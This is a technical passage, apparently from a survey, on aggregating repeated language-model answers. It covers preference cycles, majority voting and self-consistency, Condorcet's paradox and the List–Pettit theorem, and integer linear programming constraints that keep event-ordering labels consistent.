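If a model's most likely answers contain no contradiction but it gives the opposite answer one time in ten, 9% of triples are circular. A reversal rate of 19% would be enough to produce the 15.3% reported for Gemini-2.5. Studies that ask each question only once, as Lin and colleagues did for their main scores, cannot rule out this explanation. Liu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 0.7 and found that models whose repeated answers agreed more often were also more transitive. This links instability with contradiction across models, but doesn't show how many cycles would disappear with more runs.

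Xu and colleagues ran their judge at temperature zero, so their results cannot show whether a cycle reflects a strong tendency or three nearly tied decisions.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. If one ranking plus independent noise explained the answers, and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than such noise could explain. The result held when the researchers used only answers to a single wording and order of the prompt.

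This test is stricter than a search for cycles. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, the rule fails, but the most frequent answers still form a consistent order of A, B, C.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from a mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent. In their clearest factual example, they inferred rankings by population from the answers of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Denver was 41st in the most common ranking but third in two others. Triples that included Denver broke the rule 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% overall. Models based on several rankings usually predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, but the researchers acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like a mixture of rankings.

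Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two moral violations was worse. They read the probability of each answer directly from the first token instead of sampling answers. Each model faced 12 sets of seven violations, with 21 comparisons per set. The more likely answers formed a consistent ranking in 36 of the 60 cases, including 10 of 12 for GPT-5.2. Random answers would do so about once in 400 sets, so the models were far more consistent than chance, but the other 24 cases each contained a contradiction that random variation in sampling could not explain.

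Swapping the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. This combined answers to different questions and hid the contradictions, so four of the five models appeared to have a coherent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1, that ranking matched none of the individual sets.

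The method requires an immediate answer, so the researchers turned reasoning off, and their results may not hold for models that reason first. More runs of the prompts they tested would not remove the contradictions, because the most frequent answers would still contradict one another in the same ways.

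## Majority voting over repeated answers

In the original version of majority voting for language models, Wang and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning in each run, then discarded the reasoning and counted the final answers. If m runs give the answers a₁, …, aₘ, the winner is the answer a that maximises

Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if run i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise.

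Majority voting compares only the final answers, so runs that reach the same answer by different reasoning count together. In the earlier example of an explanation with three possible openings, greedy decoding always answers "after", although 58% of sampled runs end in "before". A vote over five runs gives "before" about 65% of the time, and a vote over more runs gives it more often.

Google's PaLM-540B, the largest model in the 2022 experiments, solved 56.5% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 runs. Both scores have since been surpassed, but the size of the gain made the method popular. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole text. That probability shrinks with every token, so this weighting favoured short texts, and accuracy was only 59.9%. Adjusting for length raised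 accuracy to 74.1%, no better than giving each run one vote.

Voting cannot supply an answer that the model never gives. The smallest model, UL2-20B, scored 0% on a puzzle about the last letters of four words, with or without a vote. The method also needs answers that software can match, such as numbers or labels.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each run is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote of five is right when at least three runs are right, which has probability

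10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each of five independent runs is correct with probability p = 0.6, the majority answer is correct with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. For p = 0.4, that probability is 0.317. Majority voting therefore helps a model that is usually right and hurts one that is usually wrong, and both effects grow with more runs.

| Runs | Vote is right if p = 0.6 | Vote is right if p = 0.4 |
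|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% |

An odd number of runs is better. If each run is independently right with probability p, a vote over two runs with ties broken at random is right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, so the second run does not improve accuracy.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose each run gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. A vote over five runs, with ties broken at random, picks the right answer 59.6% of the time. If all the wrong runs gave the same answer, the vote would be right 31.7% of the time.

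With enough runs, the vote almost always returns the model's most probable answer, so its accuracy depends on whether the right answer is more probable than each wrong one. Wang and colleagues assumed that it usually would be, because faulty lines of reasoning are less likely than correct ones to arrive at the same answer. That is plausible for arithmetic, where a slip can lead to almost any number, but less so for a multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong option.

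### Shared mistakes

The formula assumes that runs are independent. In one sense they are, since each run of a fixed prompt uses its own random draws, but all the runs come from one model with the same gaps in its knowledge and the same biases. Voting reduces the effect of random variation between runs but doesn't correct the errors they share. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, voting returns that answer more often than a single run would.

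An average benchmark score is therefore not enough to predict whether voting will help. Each model below scores 60% with one run on questions with two possible answers.

| Chance that a run is right | One run | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 60% | 68.3% |
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.3 on the other half | 60% | 57.7% |
| 1 on 60% of the questions, 0 on the rest | 60% | 60% |

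Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether shared preferences of this kind are enough to explain why wrong answers often win by a wide margin. They took four sets of 32 runs per question from five open-weight models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. For each set in which a wrong answer won, they used the other three sets to estimate how often the model gave each answer, then simulated independent runs with those frequencies.

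The simulated runs agreed on wrong winning answers about as strongly as the real runs did. The ratio of simulated to real agreement was between 1.00 and 1.06 for every model on both tests, and the researchers attribute the small excess to noise in their estimates. A strong wrong consensus can therefore arise from independent runs when the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than any other answer.

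The match was less close for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, at 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Those runs came from a different source, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), in which 53 participants in a graduate computing course each wrote their own prompts and ran every assigned question 50 times. Two sets of runs on the same question could therefore differ in their prompts as well as their random draws, which may explain the weaker match.

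### When two votes disagree

Repeating a vote can change the winning answer. From the same data, Zhang and colleagues paired two sets of 50 GPT-4.1-mini runs on each of 178 GPQA questions. The two sets had different winning answers on 40% of the questions, and this rate depended on how strongly the runs in one of the sets agreed.

| Share of runs that chose the winner | Questions where the other set had a different winner |
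|---|---|
| 28% to under 72% | 64% |
| 72% to under 98% | 44% |
| 98% or more | 17% |

Chance cannot explain the last row. If at least 49 runs out of 50 agree, another 50 runs of the same prompt would almost never produce a different winner. But these pairs did not repeat the same prompt, and the two sets came from different groups of participants. Nobody recorded which version of the model each person used or when. The 17% must come mostly from those differences, while the 64% probably reflects both those differences and ordinary instability.

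On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the winning answers differed on 82% of 175 questions. Even when at least 84% of the runs in one set agreed, they differed on 78%. Ding notes that many of the high-agreement errors on AIME were outputs from which the software could not extract an answer, which may partly explain this.

Near-unanimous agreement among repeated answers shows that an answer is stable under one wording of the question. To test whether it stays the same under other wordings, a developer has to reword the question.

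### Voting on hard questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared the expected accuracy of a single answer with that of a majority vote over 64 answers, question by question. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 GPQA questions at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised average accuracy across all questions from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

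Both results can hold because voting can't lower accuracy on a question below zero. If a single run is right 20% of the time and some wrong answer is more common, voting lowers accuracy by at most 20 points. If the right answer is the most common, at 40%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

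A question counts as harmed whether voting lowers its accuracy by one point or 47, so the average change in accuracy is more useful to anyone who wants more right answers. By that measure, voting helped a little, but not reliably. On the 151 questions Bahuguna set aside to test predictions, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. Llama's results are harder to interpret because its single-run accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

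Another reason stronger models can gain little from voting is that their answers hardly vary. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. It compared one greedy run with a vote over 20 runs, except for two large DeepSeek models, where the vote used five runs for one and three for the other. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them.

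| What the prompt contained | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, one run | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| The question and retrieved reference text | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| The question, an explanation of the right answer and a distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

None of these changes is larger than one point, and with 200 questions the uncertainty on each accuracy figure is several times that. When the models saw only the question, agreement between runs averaged 96.7%, where 100% means that every run chose the same option, so voting could change few answers. The added explanation raised accuracy by about 15 points, but its author knew the right answer, which a hospital would not, so that gain is an upper bound.

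Using several models instead of one doesn't remove shared mistakes either. Wind and colleagues took votes within four groups of three models. When given only the question, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. Across all conditions, the groups were on average slightly less accurate than their best member. Ding found 14 GPQA questions on which the winning answers from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong. The two models had the same wrong answer on ten of these questions, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected from how often each model chose each option letter.

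### The cost of more runs

Twenty runs generate about 20 times as much text as one, so they cost about 20 times as much. They don't have to take 20 times as long, because they don't depend on one another and can happen at the same time. The vote then takes as long as the slowest run. If one run in ten takes more than a minute, a vote of 20 takes more than a minute 88% of the time, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. In the radiology experiment, Wind and colleagues recorded an average of 42.0 seconds for one run and 46.8 seconds with voting when the prompt contained only the question. The small increase suggests that the runs overlapped.

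How many runs a question needs depends on how far its leading answer is ahead. Let p be the probability of the most likely answer and q that of its closest rival. Each run changes the leader's margin by +1, −1 or 0, with mean p − q and variance p + q − (p − q)². By the normal approximation, the leader is ahead of that rival 95% of the time after about

n = 2.7 × [p + q − (p − q)²] / (p − q)²

runs. If p is 0.40 and q is 0.10, n is about 12. If q is 0.35, n is about 800. A fixed budget of 40 runs is wasteful for the first question and far too small for the second.

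Early stopping adjusts the number of runs to the question. The most cautious rule stops when the remaining runs can no longer change the winner. In a vote of five between two answers, that happens as soon as one answer has three votes. The vote then takes 4.1 runs on average if each run is right 60% of the time, and 3.2 if each is right 95% of the time.

Less strict rules stop sampling once the leading answer seems unlikely to be overtaken. Ding simulated one such rule on the stored GPT-4.1 runs, and it used an average of 19.8 runs instead of 50. The winning answers were wrong 60.3% of the time, the same as with all 50 runs.

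Bahuguna tested a similar rule on GPQA. It took eight runs, accepted the most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a majority vote over 64 runs. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always using 64 runs, with an average of 40 runs per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Using the answer key to choose the best number of runs for each question would have done much better, raising Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%, or a few points less after correcting for choosing and scoring on the same runs. Agreement among the runs did not indicate the best number well enough to achieve this gain.

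### Skipping the vote

A *gate* is a rule that decides whether to hold a vote at all. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, built one for very small models. It starts with one greedy run and measures how far the model's first-choice token was ahead of its second choice, averaged over the whole text. The main version combines this with features such as the length of the question to estimate whether a vote would turn a wrong answer into a right one. If that seems unlikely, it keeps the greedy answer. When a share s of questions goes to a vote of N runs, the average number of runs is

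1 + (N − 1)s,

provided that the greedy run counts as one of the N votes.

The tests ran Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each in 16-bit and compressed 4-bit versions, on 400 mathematics problems with N = 5. The last column compares the gate's accuracy with that of always voting.

| Model | Votes skipped | Average runs | Accuracy retained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | 86.0% | 1.56 | 98.1% (82.5% to 112.5%) |
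| Qwen, 4-bit | 99.3% | 1.03 | 98.7% (76.5% to 120.6%) |
| Gemma, 16-bit | 44.7% | 3.21 | 98.8% (86.2% to 112.4%) |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 57.9% | 2.68 | 98.5% (77.9% to 122.0%) |

The skip rates are accurate to within five points, but the intervals for accuracy are very wide. For 4-bit Qwen, they include a loss of almost a quarter of the right answers. Yang and colleagues also chose the gate's threshold using the same questions they tested it on, which makes the retained accuracy look slightly better than it is. The 99.3% is less impressive than it sounds because voting improved that model's accuracy by only half a point, so always skipping the vote would have done almost as well.

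The gate could skip so many votes because voting introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. Depending on the model and test, voting corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of questions and replaced a right one on 3% to 10.5%. For 4-bit Qwen on MATH-500, the harder of the two tests, it introduced more errors than it corrected, so accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%.

In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a right answer, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Many of these results were probably due to chance, and another five runs might have reversed them. The researchers expect voting over more runs to do less harm, but they tested only five-run votes, with one set of runs per question.

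### Agreement as a confidence score

Developers also use the level of agreement to decide which answers to trust. Ding tested this on the 265,000 runs from the course. On GPQA, at least 80% of the runs agreed in 77% of GPT-4.1's sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The corresponding error rate for GPT-4.1-mini was 28% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

For every model and test, higher agreement between runs went with more right answers, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agreement was a poor basis for comparing models. On the same GPQA assignments, GPT-4.1's runs agreed more than GPT-4.1-mini's (89% compared with 82%), but its winning answers were right slightly less often (48% compared with 52%).

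A smaller check on newer models, with ten runs on each of 48 GPQA questions, gave similar results. When at least 80% of the runs agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these errors may come from flaws in the benchmark, since Ding found that a minority of GPQA questions seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

Some of the agreement between repeated answers on multiple-choice tests comes from an option's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions twice and ran each order 50 times. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained.

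For a weak model, agreement between runs may not predict accuracy. In Bahuguna's data, Qwen's most common answer was right on 52.5% of the questions where at least three-quarters of the runs agreed, and on 33.9% of those where fewer than half did. But for Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, although the high-agreement group had only 35 questions.

Giving more weight to runs in which the model assigns a higher probability to its final answer does not look promising either. Bahuguna measured the probability Qwen assigned to the option letter when writing it. Even in runs that disagreed with the majority, the typical odds were at least 780 million to one in favour of the chosen letter over the next best. Bahuguna found no detectable difference in this probability between right and wrong runs on the same question. As in the example with three openings, the earlier text has probably settled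 the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

Agreement is usable as a confidence score only after someone has checked it against questions with known answers, for the same model and the same kind of task. On GPQA, agreement of 80% or more from GPT-4.1 would then mean a 52% chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues show that the accuracy associated with high agreement can vary widely within a single family of models. Among the fifth of answer sets with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 42% of the time for GPT-4.1 on AIME, and 83% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step.

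## Why separate majority votes can contradict one another

When a model answers several related questions in each run, the simplest way to combine the runs is to take a majority vote on each question separately. The majority answers can then contradict one another even if no single run contains a contradiction.

Suppose a model orders three events in seven runs. Three runs give the order A, B, C, two give B, C, A, and two give C, A, B.

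| Order in the run | Runs | A or B first? | B or C first? | A or C first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 2 | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, by 5 to 2 | B, by 5 to 2 | C, by 4 to 3 |

One majority of runs puts A before B, another puts B before C, and a third puts C before A, which is a cycle. No run belongs to all three majorities.

### Condorcet's paradox

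This is Condorcet's voting paradox, which the French mathematician described in a 1785 essay on probability and collective decisions. Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, translates Condorcet's example, in which 60 voters rank three candidates. A beats B by 33 votes to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Condorcet remarked that this result implies a contradiction, and he thought it could happen only when the voters' opinions were uncertain. Chawla and colleagues note that the philosopher Ramon Llull had found the same problem in church elections five centuries earlier.

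The paradox is fairly rare when three events are ordered at random. Three runs can combine the six possible orders in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. As the number of runs grows, the figure approaches 8.8%. Cycles also become more likely as the number of items grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when voters rank n items at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and this bound approaches 1 as n grows.

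A model that can interpret the text does not order events at random, and agreement between runs makes cycles less likely. If more than half of the runs give the same complete order, that order wins the vote on every pair, so the majority results cannot contradict one another.

### The List–Pettit theorem

Changing the voting rule does not easily remove the problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts with a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts only the contract, another accepts only the breach, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority finds the defendant not liable.

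Their theorem covers any group of two or more voters. For a language model, each run takes the place of a voter. The voters judge a set of propositions that includes two basic ones, P and Q, the combined proposition "P and Q", and the negation of each proposition. Each voter's judgements, and the group's, must have three properties:

- *Completeness*: they accept at least one of every proposition and its negation.
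- *Consistency*: they never accept both a proposition and its negation.
- *Deductive closure*: they accept every proposition in the set that follows logically from the ones they accept.

The rule for combining the judgements must meet three further conditions:

- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of judgements that have these properties.
- *Anonymity*: exchanging the voters' judgements among them does not change the result.
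- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which voters accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit prove that no rule satisfies all of these requirements. In the court, "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "they were not both true" each have two votes out of three. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which judges cast those votes, and systematicity means that propositions with equal support get the same verdict, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because completeness then requires the rule to accept that there was no contract, that there was no breach, and that there was both a contract and a breach.

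For a larger odd number of voters, the proof adds pairs of voters who disagree about everything, which keeps the three counts equal. For an even number, "both" and "not both" can tie, so the rule must accept both of these statements or neither.

The same reasoning applies to the order of events. If three runs give the orders A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B, two of the three runs place A before B, two place B before C, and two place C before A. These majority labels form a cycle, so no single order satisfies all three, and rejecting all three only reverses the cycle.

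Systematicity is the most demanding condition, as List and Pettit acknowledge. A program that ignores the runs and always gives the same timeline decides each pair separately, never contradicts itself, and satisfies every requirement except systematicity. The theorem therefore excludes only rules that treat equal support equally, but any other rule needs a reason to favour one answer over another.

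### What happens when a condition is relaxed

A group can give up systematicity by voting on some questions and deducing the rest, but the result then depends on which questions it votes on first. In the seven-run example, voting on A–B and B–C gives the order A, B, C and overrides the 4–3 vote on A–C. Voting on B–C and A–C gives B, C, A, and voting on A–B and A–C gives C, A, B.

Without the completeness requirement, a rule can leave some questions open. List and Pettit describe a rule that accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of the voters support it, where k is the number of questions. Fewer than 1/k of the voters reject any one accepted answer, and there are at most k accepted answers, so at least one voter accepts them all. That voter's answers are consistent, so the accepted answers are too.

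With three questions, the threshold is two-thirds, which means at least five votes out of seven. The rule accepts "A before B" and "B before C" but not "C before A". For the 153 pairs in a story with 18 events, the rule would require unanimity unless there were more than 153 runs. But a cycle among 18 events contains at most 18 labels, so a threshold of 17/18 is enough to prevent cycles. With 20 runs, every accepted label would need at least 19 votes, which could leave many pairs undecided.

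Universal domain matters less if the runs disagree only in limited ways. Majority votes are consistent if an odd number of runs can be lined up so that, on every question, all the runs answering "yes" are on one side and all those answering "no" are on the other. The majority answers then match those of the middle run. This happens, for example, when the runs differ only on where to place one event and agree on the order of the rest.

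### Why more runs need not help

A majority vote over many runs almost always returns the model's most probable answer to each question. If those answers form a cycle, adding runs only makes the vote more likely to return that cycle.

Suppose the model produces the order A, B, C with probability 3/7 and each of the other two orders with probability 2/7, matching their frequencies in the example. With an odd number of runs, the majority votes form a cycle unless one order appears in more than half of the runs.

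| Runs | Probability that the votes form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21% |
| 7 | 44% |
| 25 | 74% |
| 101 | 93% |

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) proved a similar result for the court's problem. If each voter has a probability above one half of accepting P and of accepting Q, but below one half of accepting both, the chance of contradictory majorities approaches 1 as voters are added. If any of these inequalities is reversed, the chance approaches 0.

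List calculated how often the majorities contradict one another when each voter has a 33% chance of accepting both P and Q, 33% of accepting only P, 33% of accepting only Q, and 1% of accepting neither. The rate is 21.6% with three voters, 61.9% with 11 and 99.9% with 101. When the chance of accepting both is 55%, and the chance of accepting only P or only Q is 20% each, the rate is 29.9% with 11 voters but below 0.1% with 1,001.

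Majority votes can contradict one another even when each run is usually right. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each run judges them independently, with a 65% chance of being right about each. Only 42% of runs will accept both, so a majority vote over many runs will accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q". The contradiction disappears when accuracy rises above √0.5, or about 71%. At 80% accuracy, for example, 64% of runs accept both.

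Whether a real model behaves like the seven-run example depends on how its answers vary. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings were needed to explain each model's comparisons, using a measure that equals 1 when a single ranking has all the weight. For city populations, the measure was 1.0 for Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B but 3.0 for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle but does not always do so.

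### Voting on whole outputs

The simplest way to keep answers together is to treat each run's complete output as a single answer. In the seven-run example, the output A, B, C wins with three votes. The result is consistent if the winning output is consistent.

However, making the labels consistent can lower their accuracy somewhat. If each order's chance of being true equals its share of the runs, the order A, B, C has an expected accuracy of (5 + 5 + 3)/21, or 62%. The cyclic labels have an expected accuracy of (5 + 5 + 4)/21, or 67%, because two of the three labels are correct whichever of the three orders is true.

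Whole-output voting fails when no two runs match, because every output then has one vote. Long outputs make this likely. If two runs agree on each of 153 labels with probability 0.98, independently for each label, they produce the same full output only 4.5% of the time.

Some mismatched answers differ only in form. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) discards outputs that break the required syntax and converts outputs with the same meaning to a standard form before counting votes. *PoTRE* (2026) uses exact text matching for structured answers, but it uses a language model to identify the most common answer among free-form financial responses, so those votes depend on another model's judgement.

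Neither approach helps when the runs really disagree. When there are many possible answers, votes can scatter even if each answer is a single label. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), 20 voters diagnosed 1,500 clinical cases, with more than 100 diseases to choose from. Majority voting improved on the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points.

### Choosing the closest run or combining several

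Another option is to keep the run that differs least from the others. This method counts partial agreement between runs, so it can work even when no two runs match. In the seven-run example, any two different orders disagree on two pairs. The order A, B, C has 8 disagreements in total with the other runs, and each of the other orders has 10, so this method also chooses A, B, C.

The closest run may still contain mistakes that the other runs avoid. Suppose the true order of six events is A, B, C, D, E, F, and each of three runs reverses a different adjacent pair:

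- B, A, C, D, E, F
- A, B, D, C, E, F
- A, B, C, D, F, E

Each of the three runs has 14 of the 15 pairs right, and the runs are equally close to one another. Choosing any one run leaves one pair wrong, but a separate majority vote on each pair recovers the true order, which no run produced. These votes happen to be consistent. When separate votes contradict one another, a solver can combine the frequencies and enforce the constraints. For the seven-run example, the solver also returns A, B, C.

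*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) compared combining sampled answers with choosing one of them, on questions about cause and effect. The combining method merged several sampled causal graphs into one and used it to work out which variables a researcher should control for. On the middle of three difficulty levels, it was right 96.7% of the time. Choosing could have been right at most 82.4% of the time, because every sampled answer to the remaining questions was wrong. Merging cannot remove an error that most of the graphs share, and on the hardest level the merged graph was exactly right only 17.2% of the time and the advantage disappeared.

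### Generating graphs from text

*Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests a method of this kind called AbsCon, which turns a written description into a graph of labelled nodes and connections. The tests cover flowcharts, taxonomies that arrange concepts in a tree, and small programs that answer questions about a scene. A graph is consistent if it obeys the rules for its type. For instance, a taxonomy must have one root and no cycles, and every concept except the root must have exactly one parent.

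The researchers generated ten graphs per description at a temperature of 0.7. AbsCon matches equivalent nodes across the graphs and calculates the share P(a) of graphs that contain each node or connection a. A solver then sets xₐ to 1 to include the element or 0 to leave it out, so as to maximise

Σₐ [xₐ log P(a) + (1 − xₐ) log(1 − P(a))],

subject to the rules. Without the rules, this would keep every element that appears in more than half of the graphs, just as separate majority votes would.

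The table gives the results for 100 taxonomies. The comparison method voted on each connection separately, using the same ten graphs.

| Model | F1, one run | F1, separate votes | F1, AbsCon | Obey the rules, one run | Obey the rules, separate votes | Obey the rules, AbsCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.2 | 54.3 | 73.8 | 78% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 64.0 | 75.9 | 83% | 75% | 99% |
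| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8 | 44.6 | 68.8 | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.1 | 63.1 | 75.9 | 95% | 80% | 100% |

Separate voting was less accurate than a single run for every model. It raised precision but lowered recall, probably because votes for a concept's parent often split. If a concept has one parent in four graphs, a second in three and a third in another three, no parent has a majority and the concept stays unattached. AbsCon has to give it a parent, and the most frequent one is often right.

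The benefit of AbsCon varied by task. On 326 flowcharts, Chen and colleagues found that its average F1 gain over a single run was only 0.8 points. Separate voting had cut the share of flowcharts that obeyed the rules from 93–97% to 51–71%, and AbsCon raised it to 97–99%.

On 300 program questions, average accuracy across the four models was 52% with one run, 37% with a separate vote on each of the program's connections, and 79% with AbsCon. A simpler method reached 77% by running all ten programs, discarding those that failed and taking a majority vote on the remaining answers. When software can run or check each output, discarding invalid ones and voting on the results may achieve most of the gain without merging the outputs.

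AbsCon's accuracy levelled off at around five to eight graphs. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on taxonomies and programs fell slightly as more graphs were added. Chen and colleagues suspect that the small model repeated the same mistakes, which gave those mistakes more weight in the combined graph.

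## How integer linear programming enforces transitivity and symmetry

When majority votes contradict one another, a solver can replace them with the best-supported set of labels that obeys the rules. Integer linear programming (ILP) gives every possible label a variable that is 1 if the label is selected and 0 if it is not, then finds the selection with the most total support that the rules allow. "Linear" means that each formula only adds variables multiplied by fixed numbers.

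ILP was used for another language task before it was applied to event ordering. Roth and Yih (2004), in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, used it to label the names in a sentence as people, places or organisations, together with the relations between them. In one of their examples, a murder takes place at JFK and the assassin's surname is KFJ. Only people can kill or be killed, so the "kill" relation helps to identify which name is the place. Roth and Yih left such rules out when training the classifiers that scored each label and applied the rules only at the end, so a developer could add a rule without retraining anything.

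Bramsen, Deshpande and colleagues (2006) used the same approach in *Inducing Temporal Graphs* to put segments of a text in time order. Denis and Muller (2011) say in *Predicting Globally-Coherent Temporal Structures from Texts via Endpoint Inference and Graph Decomposition* that the approach works well when the only relation is that one thing precedes another. Labels such as "includes" and "vague" make the rules more complicated.

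### The objective and the constraints

For events i and j and a label r, let x(i, j, r) be 1 if the program gives the pair that label, and 0 if it does not. Let s(i, j, r) be the support for the label, such as the share of runs that chose it. The program maximises

Σ s(i, j, r) · x(i, j, r),

where the sum covers every pair and every label. In words: add up the support for the chosen labels, and make the total as large as possible.

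The first constraint is

Σᵣ x(i, j, r) = 1,

which means that each pair gets exactly one label. With no other constraint, the program would choose the best-supported label for each pair, just as separate majority votes do.

For symmetry, let r̄ be the inverse of r. "Before" and "after" are each other's inverses, while "equal" and "vague" are their own. The constraint is

x(i, j, r) = x(j, i, r̄),

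or in words: i has relation r to j exactly when j has the inverse relation to i. A program can also satisfy this rule by storing each pair in one direction only. Either way, every label needs an inverse. Eirew and colleagues left the label "overlap" out of one dataset because its annotators had not recorded a counterpart for the opposite direction.

The simplest transitivity constraint is

x(i, j, before) + x(j, k, before) − x(i, k, before) ≤ 1.

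The constraint requires that if i is before j and j is before k, then i is before k. When the first two variables are both 1, the left side is 2 unless the third is also 1, so the program must choose "i before k". When only one of the first two is 1, the constraint holds for either value of the third.

Each constraint covers only three events, but together they also exclude longer cycles. Suppose the labels were A before B, B before C, C before D, and D before A. The first two labels force A before C. Combined with C before D, that forces A before D, which contradicts D before A.

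### Which labels two others allow

Some pairs of labels narrow down the third without settling it. Let Trans(r₁, r₂) be the set of labels that i and k can have when i has relation r₁ to j and j has relation r₂ to k. The general constraint is

x(i, j, r₁) + x(j, k, r₂) − Σ x(i, k, r₃) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers every label r₃ in Trans(r₁, r₂). In words: if the program chooses r₁ and r₂, it must choose one of the labels they allow for the third pair. Ning, Feng and Roth (2017), in *A Structured Learning Approach to Temporal Relation Extraction*, introduced this version. Earlier programs had included a constraint only where two labels determined a single third label, and so ignored the partial information in other combinations.

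For the labels "before", "after", "equal" and "vague", when they compare only the starting times of events, the permitted combinations are as follows.

| A to B | B to C | Permitted labels for A to C |
|---|---|---|
| before | before | before |
| before | equal | before |
| equal | equal | equal |
| before | after | any of the four |
| before | vague | before, vague |
| equal | vague | vague |
| vague | vague | any of the four |

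The other combinations follow by swapping "before" and "after" or by reading the chain backwards.

*Joint Reasoning for Temporal and Causal Relations* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2018) gives a table for six labels, adding "includes" and "is included" for events that last some time. Suppose a storm came before a power cut, and the power cut happened during a strike. The strike may have begun after the storm, or it may already have been under way. The table therefore permits "before", "is included" or "vague" between the storm and the strike, but not "after".

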